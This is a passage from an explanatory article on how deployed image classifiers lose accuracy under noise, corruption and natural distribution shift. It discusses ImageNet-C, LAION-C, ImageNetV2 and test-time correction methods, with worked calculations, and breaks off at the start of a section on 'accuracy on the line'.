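# Reliability of deployed image classifiers under noise and distribution shift, and how much runtime correction adds

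## Image classifiers, shifted images and correction at runtime

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as species of animal, types of vehicle or stages of eye disease. Nearly all classifiers in use today are neural networks, which learn from training images that people have labelled. A network that does well on its developers' test images often does worse in use, where the pictures may be noisy or blurred, or come from a camera or a country that the training images did not cover. Developers can limit this loss of accuracy by changing how they train the network. Runtime correction means trying to recover accuracy after deployment by changing the model, the incoming picture or the output. The baseline for judging such attempts is the source model, which is the classifier as it was at the end of training, and its clean accuracy, which is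 the share of unshifted test images it classifies correctly.

### From pixels to an answer

A digital photograph enters the network as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using weights learned in training, and the last layer produces one score for each class. These scores (logits) can take any value. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the usual next step, in which the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

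p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_k is the score of class k and K is the number of classes. The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. The class with the largest probability is the answer, and that probability is the model's confidence.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, cat, dog and fox, and gives a sharp photograph of a cat the scores 4, 2 and 0. Softmax turns them into 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. In fog the same cat gets 2, 1 and 0, hence 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The answer is still "cat", but the probability is more spread out. Entropy measures the spread:

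H = −(p_1 log p_1 + … + p_K log p_K)

With natural logarithms, H is 0.44 for the sharp photograph and 0.83 for the foggy one. It would be 0 if one class had all the probability, and 1.10 if the three classes shared it equally. The foggy scores are half the sharp ones, so doubling them would lower the entropy to 0.44 without changing the predicted class. Low entropy therefore shows only that a model is confident. Many runtime correction methods still use entropy as a stand-in for error because they can compute it without labels.

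Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the share of correct answers. In Guo and colleagues' example, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 gets 80 right. To compute the expected calibration error, they sort predictions into groups of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If a model classifies 60 images at confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right (80%), and classifies 40 images at confidence 0.6 and gets 24 right (60%), the error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A model can have a calibration error of zero and still be inaccurate, for example if it is right half the time and always reports a confidence of 0.5.

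### What a test score measures

Developers estimate a network's accuracy on held-out images, which were not used in training. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, notes the usual assumption that these images come from the same distribution as the training data, which in practice means the same mix of scenes, cameras and classes. A large test set makes the estimate precise for that mix. With 50,000 images, sampling error on an accuracy of 76% is about 0.4 percentage points either way. Adding more images from the same source would not show how accurate the network is on images from another source.

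A network can also score well by relying on patterns that hold only in the dataset used to train and test it. Modas gives the example of a fish against a grass field, which a network mistakes for a rabbit because of the background. If fish almost never appear on grass in the training images, they almost never do in the held-out images either, so the test cannot expose the error.

Accuracy can fall sharply when images are degraded. Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026) report in *Tempora* that ResNet-50, a standard network, reaches 76.1% accuracy on the photograph collection ImageNet but only 18% on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded copies of those photographs. Adhikarla, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* that even a model with 99% test accuracy may not have learned conditions that nobody thought to include, such as different lighting.

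### Changed images, changed frequencies, unknown classes

A distribution shift is any difference between the images and labels a classifier was trained on and those it encounters in use. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, define its main types by what changes and what stays fixed. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images, p(x), changes, but the relation between an image x and its correct label y, p(y|x), does not. Sreeram and colleagues give the example of wildfire smoke, which casts an orange haze over familiar objects without changing what they are.

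Under label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change while p(x|y), the look of each class, stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a pneumonia predictor used during an outbreak. In an illustration with invented numbers, 10% of the patients in training had pneumonia, and the model gives a certain X-ray a 0.30 probability of pneumonia. The outbreak then raises the share of pneumonia patients to 40%, which makes the sick four times as common as before and the healthy two thirds as common. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies the odds of pneumonia by six, so the correct probability for the same X-ray rises to 0.72 and the better answer changes from "healthy" to "pneumonia".

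Restoring the image would not help with that X-ray, and reweighting the classes would do little for the car in the haze. Xiao and Snoek find that the large majority of adaptation methods address covariate shift, but moving a classifier to a new site tends to bring both covariate shift and label shift. For example, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, use chest X-ray collections that differ in scanner, patient population and disease prevalence at once. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a label shift also satisfies the definition of covariate shift when the image fully determines the label.

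Images of classes that the model never learned are a separate problem, which *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats as semantic shift, with a bicycle as the unknown object. Given a bicycle, the cat, dog and fox classifier still assigns the three animals probabilities that sum to one, so a correction can only replace one wrong animal with another. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the classifier should make no prediction. That survey also uses "semantic (label) shift" for new classes, so "label shift" in the literature can mean a change in the list of classes or in their frequencies.

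### Why a degraded image gets a wrong answer

How much a correction can help depends on what caused the error. Sometimes the image has lost the information needed to classify it. Heavy blur, for example, can remove the markings that distinguish two species of bird, and no processing of that image alone can recover them. Restoration software can add plausible feathers, but it bases them on its training images, so the restored picture is a guess about the bird.

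Classifiers sometimes mislabel an image that still contains the information needed to label it correctly. Modas describes deliberately constructed alterations, too slight for a person to notice, that change a network's answer to an arbitrary class. Ordinary degradations vary in how much computation they take to correct. Sreeram and colleagues contrast brightness changes, which shift all pixels uniformly and take little computation to correct, with Gaussian noise, which disturbs each pixel independently and takes more.

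Sometimes the label is ambiguous. If a photograph shows a laptop and a mug but only "laptop" counts as correct, a model that answers "mug" is marked wrong, even though nothing in the picture indicates which object the annotator would choose.

Runtime correction can help only when an image contains information that the classifier fails to use. Even an ideal classifier can do no better than pick the most probable class given the image, and its chance of being right is that class's probability. If an ideal classifier would average 70% accuracy on a set of badly blurred pictures, correction can raise a model's accuracy to at most 70%. This ceiling is usually unknown because nobody observes the ideal probabilities directly. When a picture contains too little information or has two defensible labels, the sensible remedy is a second photograph or a person's judgement.

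### Points of intervention

Developers and operators can act at several places between training and the final answer. The table sets out the typical needs of each.

| Point of intervention | Labels | Incoming images | Extra time in use | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Many | None | None | All of it |
| Incoming image | None in use | One | Slight to very long | Usually, to build the repair tool |
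| Internal statistics | None | Usually a batch | Slight | None |
| Weights | None, or a few | Usually many batches | Considerable | None, or a changed training run |
| Output | A held-out labelled set | One to rescale confidence, many to estimate class frequencies | Slight | A held-out part |
| Decision to answer | Some, to set a threshold | One | Slight, plus a person's time | None |

Developers have the most labels during training, but they have to anticipate how images will shift after deployment. They often add altered copies of their training images, but Modas warns that training on rotations of up to 10 degrees may not prepare a classifier for larger ones.

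Test-time adaptation (TTA) is runtime correction that uses unlabelled incoming images to adjust the model or its prediction rule. The lightest methods use the new images only to recompute the average and spread by which batch normalization layers rescale intermediate values in many networks. Xiao and Snoek note that these estimates are inaccurate when the images are few or come from several distributions. Heavier methods update the weights. Some need a second, self-supervised task during the original training, so they cannot be used on a finished model that somebody else trained. Others minimize entropy and can start from any trained classifier, but wrong predictions feed into the next update, so errors accumulate.

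Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, state what has to hold for such updates to help. Let g be the gradient of the true loss, which the method cannot see, and h the gradient of its label-free substitute. Their assumption is

h · g ≥ α|g|² − ζ

where α is positive and ζ stands for the substitute's imperfection. While g is large, the right side is positive, and a small step that lowers the substitute also lowers the true loss. Once the model is close to the best it can do, |g|² falls below ζ/α and the inequality no longer excludes a step in the wrong direction. Adaptation has the weakest guarantee where there is least to gain.

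Temperature scaling corrects the classifier's output by dividing all scores by one number, fitted on held-out labelled images. In the fog example, dividing 4, 2 and 0 by two gives 2, 1 and 0, which changes the confidence but not the answer. Temperature scaling can therefore improve calibration but not accuracy. Reweighting for label shift can change answers. The procedure in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) first calibrates the predictions on held-out training data and then adapts them to the new class frequencies.

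Selective prediction does not change the model. The system answers only when an image passes a confidence or quality test, and sends the rest to a person or a fallback system. The threshold for passing is ideally set using labelled images from the place of use, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) notes that a representative set is often unavailable in deployment. Other methods that need tuning have the same problem.

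### The share of lost accuracy recovered

A gain in accuracy means little until one knows how much there was to regain. The share of lost accuracy recovered is

(corrected accuracy − uncorrected accuracy) / (clean accuracy − uncorrected accuracy)

A hypothetical classifier has an accuracy of 76% on clean images, 40% on shifted images, and 52% on shifted images after correction. The correction recovers 12 of the 36 points lost, or one third. If the shift had lowered accuracy only to 60%, the same 12-point gain would have recovered three quarters of the loss. Both gains would be reported as 12 points, although corrected accuracy is 24 points below clean accuracy in the first case and 4 points below in the second.

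The ranking of gains from runtime correction can reverse depending on whether they are measured in percentage points or as a share of the lost accuracy. Sreeram and colleagues tested Tent, a method that minimizes entropy, on ResNet-50 without a time limit. Tent raised accuracy from 2.64% to 31.27% under impulse noise and from 59.13% to 67.47% on brightened images. The gain under noise was more than three times as large in percentage points. Relative to the clean accuracy of 76.1%, however, Tent recovered about 39% of the loss under noise and 49% under brightness.

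The share of lost accuracy that a correction recovers turns negative when the correction does harm, and it becomes erratic when the original loss was small. If clean accuracy is 76% and a correction lowers accuracy on shifted images from 75% to 74%, the share is minus 100%. The measure also treats clean accuracy as the target, which is unrealistic for images that have lost their information. The share needs to be reported with the accuracies themselves.

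### Reliability beyond average accuracy

Adhikarla and colleagues define robustness as consistency between training and test performance, and accept that a model that performs badly on both can therefore count as robust. People who rely on a model's answers also need it to be accurate, and to have several other properties that an average doesn't show.

Runtime correction should not damage what already worked. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?*, recomputed batch normalization statistics on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small pictures with 15 kinds of degradation. Average accuracy rose from 57.48% to 78.02%, but it fell from 91.2% to 90.6% on brightened pictures, the easiest kind for the source model, and from 73.1% to 71.4% under JPEG compression. These losses are small, but the correction would make results worse for an operator whose camera mostly delivers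 such pictures. Zhang and colleagues therefore also count new errors, meaning predictions that were right before the correction and wrong after it.

Classifiers also have to stay reliable as conditions change. In another of their experiments, on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a correction that combined new statistics with mirrored views worked well when the images arrived in mixed order. When images of the same class arrived together, its accuracy was 22.58%, compared with 50.88% for the unchanged model. A fall this far below the unchanged model is a collapse. Zhang and colleagues' measure of net batch harm, which adds up only the batches that got worse, was 32.41 points, so the batches that improved offset only about 4 points of that loss. A controller that used a few labels to choose a prediction rule for each batch avoided the damage, but its accuracy of 51.28% was barely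 higher than the unchanged model's.

Part of the problem is that neighbouring images resemble one another, so they carry less information than the same number of independent images. Zhou and colleagues derive a bound in which a batch of B images counts as B/C independent ones, where C = 1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ) and ϱ is the factor by which dependence between images decays per time step. For ϱ = 0.25, C is 5, and a batch of 64 counts as about 13. They also propose judging a method by its recovery time, the number of steps after a shift until the chance of exceeding a chosen excess error stays below a chosen level. They measure excess error against the best nearby model that the label-free objective can reach, whose accuracy may itself be well below the accuracy on clean images.

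A classifier's confidence must also remain reliable, especially when it determines whether a person looks at the image. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that the networks of the time were overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer ones were underconfident on ordinary images. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's error to 0.016, but under severe corruption it made calibration worse. For EVA, another newer network, calibration error was 0.018 higher with temperature scaling than without it at the second-worst severity, and 0.034 higher at the worst. This is probably because shift raises confidence relative to accuracy, which partly offsets a model's underconfidence. Recalibrating on clean images removes that underconfidence, so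 the same shift leaves the model overconfident. Across eight tasks, from wildlife to mammography, Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often meant worse calibration on unshifted images.

Correction must also be fast because, as Sreeram and colleagues point out, a correct prediction is useless once a robot has committed to an action. If correction is so slow that the system processes only half of the arriving images and loses the rest, the corrected model must be right twice as often as the source model on the images it processes to get as many right overall.

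## Blurred, noisy and distorted images: from ImageNet-C to LAION-C

ImageNet-C is the standard test of how well image classifiers work on degraded pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They used software to degrade the validation photographs of ImageNet, which fall into 1,000 classes. Every degraded picture has a clean original with the same label, so any difference in accuracy between the degraded and clean sets comes from the degradation.

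### Fifteen corruptions and one score

Hendrycks and Dietterich's main set has 15 types of image degradation, which they call corruptions. Three are noise: Gaussian noise, which appears in low light; shot noise, which comes from the discrete nature of light; and impulse noise, which bit errors can cause. Four are blurs, from poor focus, frosted glass, a moving camera and a camera moving quickly towards its subject. Another four, snow, frost, fog and changed brightness, imitate weather and daylight. The remaining four are changed contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

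Each of the 15 corruptions is applied at five severities to 50,000 photographs, producing 3.75 million images. The programs vary the corruption between photographs where they can, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next. They save the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so the noise test also slightly measures how well a classifier handles compression.

Networks are not supposed to train on these corruptions, because a good score on a corruption seen in training would be weak evidence of performance on an unexpected one. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which networks tuned on one type of blur did not do well on other types, and tuning on several blurs sometimes made performance slightly worse.

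To compute the score for one corruption, let E_s be the share of pictures that a network gets wrong at severity s, and A_s the same share for AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error is

CE = (E_1 + E_2 + E_3 + E_4 + E_5) / (A_1 + A_2 + A_3 + A_4 + A_5)

Dividing a classifier's error rate on each corruption by AlexNet's makes hard and easy corruptions more comparable. The average of these ratios over all 15 corruptions, in per cent, is the mean corruption error (mCE), so AlexNet's mCE is 100. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, with values from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass. It misclassified 23.9% of clean photographs, compared with 43.5% for AlexNet. From AlexNet in 2012 to ResNet-50, errors therefore fell by nearly half on clean photographs but by less than a quarter, on average, on corrupted ones.

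A second score, the relative corruption error, subtracts each network's clean error before comparing it with AlexNet. Suppose AlexNet gets 45% of clean pictures and 80% of foggy ones wrong, and a newer network gets 25% and 60% wrong. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80, or 75%. Fog raised both networks' error rates by 35 points, so its relative corruption error is 35/35, or 100%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in real networks, with negligible change in relative robustness from AlexNet to ResNet.

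Sreeram and colleagues report that a ResNet-50's accuracy falls from 76.1% to 18% at the highest severity, and research on runtime correction usually starts from this setting. Some of that loss may be impossible to correct. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representations, omits the highest severity because the degradation often hides the object.

The mCE also weights its 15 corruptions equally, so frosted glass counts as much as motion blur. Yet Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as in the real world. An operator whose camera is mounted on a vehicle would do better to weight the corruptions by how often they appear in that camera's images.

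### Training on altered pictures

One remedy is augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training pictures. AugMix, a widely used method, makes each altered copy as follows:

1. Draw three chains of one to three simple operations, such as rotating, shearing or reducing the number of colours.
2. Apply each chain to its own copy of the photograph.
3. Blend the three results, with random weights that add up to one.
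4. Blend that mixture with the original photograph, again with a random weight.

The blending adds variety while keeping the object recognisable. For each photograph the program makes two such mixtures and trains the network on

loss = L(p, y) + λ · JS(p, p′, p″)

Here p is the network's prediction for the clean photograph, p′ and p″ are its predictions for the two mixtures, and L is the usual classification loss against the label y. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far the three predictions lie from their average, and λ sets its weight. JS is zero when the predictions agree, so training pushes the network towards the same prediction for all three versions. AugMix leaves out contrast and brightness changes because ImageNet-C contains them.

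DeepAugment alters the training photographs by passing them through a second network, trained to reproduce images, for instance by compressing and rebuilding them. It first changes this network at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or flipping their signs. The output still shows the object, but with smears, false colours and textures that developers would be unlikely to program by hand. The classifier trains on these pictures with the original labels. Developers can combine the two methods.

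Modas proposes PRIME, which alters images using simple families of random transformations with maximum entropy, so the transformations are as varied as the limits on their strength allow. In his experiments, how the altered versions were mixed mattered, and robustness to corruptions traded off against accuracy.

Such training may not prepare a network for degradations that nobody foresaw. According to *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie found in 2021 that augmentations worked well on ImageNet-C only because they resembled its corruptions. Excluding the test's exact operations from training, as AugMix does, therefore doesn't ensure that the test corruptions are unfamiliar to the network. A developer who knows that the camera will produce motion blur can take advantage of this resemblance by training on similar images. When the degradations aren't known in advance,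 a good ImageNet-C score is weak evidence of how the network will perform in other conditions. Training with augmentations also changes how much runtime correction can still help.

### Pretraining on pictures from the web

Developers can also start from a network trained on a very large collection of web images. The best-known example, OpenAI's CLIP, consists of an image network and a text network trained together on about 400 million images with their captions. Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs, computes the similarity of every image to every caption, and adjusts both networks so that the N true pairs score higher than the N² − N false ones. Developers can fine-tune the image network on ImageNet, or use CLIP as it is and choose the class whose name best matches the image.

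Such models do much better on ImageNet-C than models trained on ImageNet alone. But the web is full of blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures, so Li and colleagues question whether these scores still measure robustness to unfamiliar distortions. They searched for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related concepts in LAION, an open collection of web pictures that many developers use for pretraining, and easily found pictures similar to those in ImageNet-C.

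The LAION-C paper also compares image collections by Fréchet inception distance, which uses the mean and covariance of the features that a network computes from the images. ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, and LAION-C, the paper's new test, was about 70. As further evidence, the paper reports that models all score similarly high on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, while their scores on LAION-C vary widely.

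The search result is the most persuasive of these. A test can be difficult because its pictures have lost information, so difficulty is weak evidence of whether the models have seen similar pictures, and the distance describes only whole collections. The evidence shows that ImageNet-C can no longer rule out the possibility that web-trained models are robust to blur because they were exposed to it, but does not prove that this is the reason.

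### Six distortions that are rare on the web

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from 273 ImageNet validation photographs for each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, after removing by hand any that showed objects from two classes. They applied six artificial distortions at five intensities, producing 131,040 images. They set the highest intensity so that either people or a mid-sized vision transformer, ViT-B, would do no better than guessing, which has an accuracy of 6.25%.

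They tested 58 vision models, and also tested the multimodal systems GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a subset of 48,000 images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five intensities. "Best model" is the highest score in their full listing, which may come from a different model in each row.

| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Best model | GPT-4o | Best person | Average person |
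| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | Other photographs of similar colour replace small tiles | 53.6 | 42.8 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Glitched | Regions slide sideways and colour channels separate | 78.2 | 65.1 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Vertical Lines | Short, bent vertical strokes replace the image | 58.2 | 45.4 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | Cells of a 14 × 14 grid become lighter or darker | 98.6 | 80.1 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
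| Geometric Shapes | 150 to 1,000 shapes cover the picture | 81.0 | 54.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 100 to 1,200 scraps of other photographs cover the picture | 53.4 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

The human scores come from 19 university students with normal or corrected vision. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. They practised on other distortions so that they would not get used to the ones in the test. Each student classified 600 pictures covering only two of the six distortions, which gave 11,400 answers in total.

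The "best person" in each row is therefore the best of about six people, judged on 300 pictures, with a sampling error of nearly 6 points either way. On Mosaic, Glitched and Vertical Lines, the best person and the best model differ by less than that, so these results are best read as ties. But people beat every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines. On the other three distortions, the best model leads by 18 to 41 points, far more than chance could explain.

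Averaged over all six distortions, the best model, EVA-G, reached 67.5%. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, GPT-4o reached 54.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2% and the average person 47.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with a modern training recipe scored 19.9%, although its accuracy on clean images from the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 81.2%. In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich still took it for granted that people handled corrupted images better than networks did.

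EVA-G learned by predicting hidden parts of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that such training may explain why models do well when something covers the object. It cannot be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2-L also learned from pictures with hidden parts and scored 43.8% on Stickers but only 11.8% on Geometric Shapes.

Web pretraining does not explain the ranking either. A ViT-B pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%, while another ViT-B, trained only on a larger version of ImageNet with heavy augmentation, scored 47.1%. The two models use different patch sizes, so the comparison is not clean, but it still suggests that billions of web images are not enough by themselves to make a model robust to new distortions.

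People and models also fail on different pictures. Let p_o be the share of pictures on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and p_e the share one would expect if their errors were unrelated. Error consistency is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If a person and a model are each right on 60% of pictures, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and agreement on 71% of pictures gives a κ of about 0.4. The values Li and colleagues measured went no higher than about 0.45. On Stickers, GPT-4o's mistakes typically came from the content of the scraps, as if the picture underneath were not there. A person can therefore catch some of a model's errors even where the person is less accurate on average, if someone can tell which pictures to pass on to them.

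### Was the information still in the picture?

Low scores on LAION-C could mean that the distortions had destroyed the information needed to identify the object. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H on more than 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with LAION-C distortions, then tested it on LAION-C, whose photographs it had not seen. ViT-H is a large transformer that had already been pretrained by CLIP's method on two billion LAION pictures and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Higher accuracy after the additional training would mean that the distorted pictures contained usable information that the original model had missed.

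The model scored 99.8% on clean pictures from the 16 classes before this tuning and 99.2% after it. The table's share of lost accuracy recovered is calculated from the averages before and after tuning, with 99.8% as clean accuracy.

| Distortion | Before (%) | After (%) | Share of lost accuracy recovered | After, at the highest intensity (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 65% | 47.7 |
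| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 90% | 93.4 |
| Vertical Lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 87% | 90.0 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 83% | 92.5 |
| Geometric Shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 72% | 73.7 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 57% | 14.3 |

At the highest intensity of Vertical Lines, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. Most of the original errors there were failures to use information still in the picture, which a correction could in principle repair. At the highest intensity of Stickers, accuracy rose only from 8.1% to 14.3%. The stickers cover 92% of the object at that level, so the information may well be gone, though one model's failure to learn doesn't prove it.

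The size of the gain from tuning is uncertain for two distortions, Stickers and Geometric Shapes, because Li and colleagues' summary figures differ from their breakdown by intensity. For Stickers, the breakdown averages 45.4% before tuning and 61.0% after, so the share recovered would be 29%, about half the value in the table. For Geometric Shapes, the breakdown averages 12.3% before tuning, against 64.4% in the summary, while the two figures after tuning nearly agree. The two sets of figures match closely for the other four distortions.

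Li and colleagues also warn that the tuned model probably relies on "spurious" features, which people would not use to recognise the object. In a photograph of a boat, one such feature could be the water still visible between the stickers. Like the grass behind the fish in Modas's example, it would mislead the model once the background changes. The accuracy after tuning therefore shows how much was recoverable in this dataset, and less could be recoverable in a deployment with other backgrounds.

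Li and colleagues ran the experiment as a diagnostic and do not recommend such tuning as a way to make models robust. Its result is a very optimistic target for runtime correction, because the tuning used hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures with the same distortions as the test. A method that works after deployment usually has no labels and far fewer pictures.

### Where the best trained models stand

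Meta's DINOv3, which was trained on images without captions, has the best recent ImageNet-C result among strong general-purpose vision models. The *DINOv3* paper (2025) compares large pretrained networks by leaving each one unchanged and training a single linear layer on top to classify ImageNet. The ImageNet-C column gives an error score, so lower is better.

| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error score |
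| --- | --- | --- |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder (PEcore) | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 33.0 |

Researchers usually divide ImageNet-C errors by AlexNet's, so a score of 19.6 does not mean 80.4% accuracy, but the ranking of networks is still informative. SigLIP 2 is more accurate than DINOv2 and DINOv3 on clean photographs but less accurate on corrupted ones, so choosing between them by clean accuracy would give the less robust network. Captions are evidently not essential for robustness to corruptions, since both DINO networks were trained without them.

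Training on web images does not guarantee high accuracy on distorted ones. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an unmodified CLIP averages 25.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C, with 13.0% under Gaussian noise and 55.0% under changed brightness. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of everyday edits, such as JPEG compression and contrast adjustment, and found that the models were generally not robust. The edits changed the embedding, which is the numerical summary a model computes for an image, and classifiers that relied on these embeddings lost accuracy.

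Two benchmarks older than LAION-C were also designed as successors to ImageNet-C. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie built ImageNet-C-bar from 10 corruptions chosen to differ from the original 15. ImageNet-3DCC has 12 corruptions, many of which account for depth, so that fog, for example, thickens with distance. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests two small transformers on both benchmarks at the highest severity, using a technique that saves computation by reducing the number of image patches processed. With the better of two settings, DeiT-S reached 70.2% under Perlin noise and 52.9% under plasma noise, two cloud-like patterns from ImageNet-C-bar. ViT-S reached 66.9% and 36.1%. The gap between the two networks was therefore about 3 points under Perlin noise and 17 under plasma noise, and a buyer could hardly have predicted the second gap from the first.

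Results from these small networks are weak evidence of the limits of the largest ones. The LAION-C scores for multimodal models are also dated, because they come from 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini. Newer systems may do considerably better.

Multimodal systems that answer questions about pictures can sometimes guess the answer from the question alone, so *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) includes a run without any picture alongside its 133 altered settings. It also reports the largest loss at low severity, which an average over all settings would hide. A model that handles most mild degradations well but fails badly on one is a risk for an operator whose camera produces that one.

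Accuracy can mislead when images are only slightly degraded. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 multimodal models on multiple-choice questions about pictures with 19 types of corruption, each at five severities. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy while making the probabilities that the models assigned to the options less reliable. Some of the newly correct answers were unstable. Sui and colleagues chose pictures on which corruption changes the predictions, so their results do not show how common this is in ordinary use. Still, an operator who plans to use confidence scores to decide which pictures a person should see has reason to check the reliability of those scores as well as the accuracy.

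## Newly collected photographs: ImageNetV2, hospitals and camera traps

Most images that a deployed classifier processes are new photographs with no clean original for comparison, unlike the images in ImageNet-C and LAION-C. Researchers call it a natural distribution shift when new, unedited images differ from the training images. Tests on such images are closer to deployment, but a drop in accuracy is harder to explain because cameras, scenes and labelling can all differ at once.

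### The ImageNet test set, built a second time

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the procedure behind the ImageNet test set as closely as they could:

1. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures of each of the 1,000 classes, uploaded at around the same time as the originals.
2. They showed the candidates to paid online workers in grids of 48 and asked them to select every picture that contained the class. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency.
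3. They mixed pictures from the old test set into the grids, to learn how often the same workers would select those.
4. For each class they drew ten new pictures whose selection frequencies followed the distribution of the old ones, and removed mislabelled pictures by hand.

The resulting set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs. Every network did worse on it, usually by 11 to 14 points.

| Network | Old test set (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Loss (points) |
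| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 |

PNASNet was the most accurate network on the old set. Its accuracy with five guesses per picture fell from 96% on that set to 90% on the new one, about the accuracy of the ImageNet competition winners in 2013 and 2014.

### Three explanations for the loss

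Sampling error is too small to explain the loss of accuracy. With 10,000 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for measured accuracy extends at most one percentage point either way.

Recht and colleagues found that newer networks gained slightly more on ImageNetV2 than on the old test set, about 1.1 points for every point on the old set, and that the ranking of the networks hardly changed. This is evidence against overfitting to the old test set, the explanation most people would have expected for the lower scores on ImageNetV2. Researchers had spent years choosing and tuning networks by their scores on the same pictures, and if some of the progress had applied only to those pictures, newer networks should have gained less on ImageNetV2. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, the result doesn't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every network's ImageNetV2 score by the same number of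 points.

To check whether the new pictures were harder, they built two more test sets from the same pool of candidates. One used pictures that at least 70% of the workers had selected, and the other used the ten pictures selected most often in each class.

| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2, matched to the old set | 0.73 | −11.8 |
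| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Ten most selected per class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

Choosing different correctly labelled pictures from the same website therefore changed average accuracy by 14 points. That is about the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and others with similar accuracy.

But selection frequency, at least as measured, cannot be the whole explanation. The old test set averaged 0.71, so by this measure ImageNetV2 should have been very slightly easier. The matching may have been imperfect. Ten answers give a noisy estimate, and if the new pool contained more doubtful pictures than the old test set, a new picture with seven votes out of ten was more likely than an old one to be a doubtful picture that scored well by chance. Recht and colleagues suspect small differences in how people annotated the pictures. They found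 that neither retuning the networks nor training on part of the new data accounted for the loss of accuracy.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment in which people classified the old and new ImageNet pictures with similar accuracy. This suggests that the new pictures contain most of the information needed to classify them, so a correction could in principle recover much of the accuracy that classifiers lose. It is much less clear what the correction should do, since there is no noise or fog to remove.

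### Accuracy on the line

If one plots each network's accuracy on the new set against its accuracy on the old set, the points fall almost exactly on a line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how widely this relationship holds.

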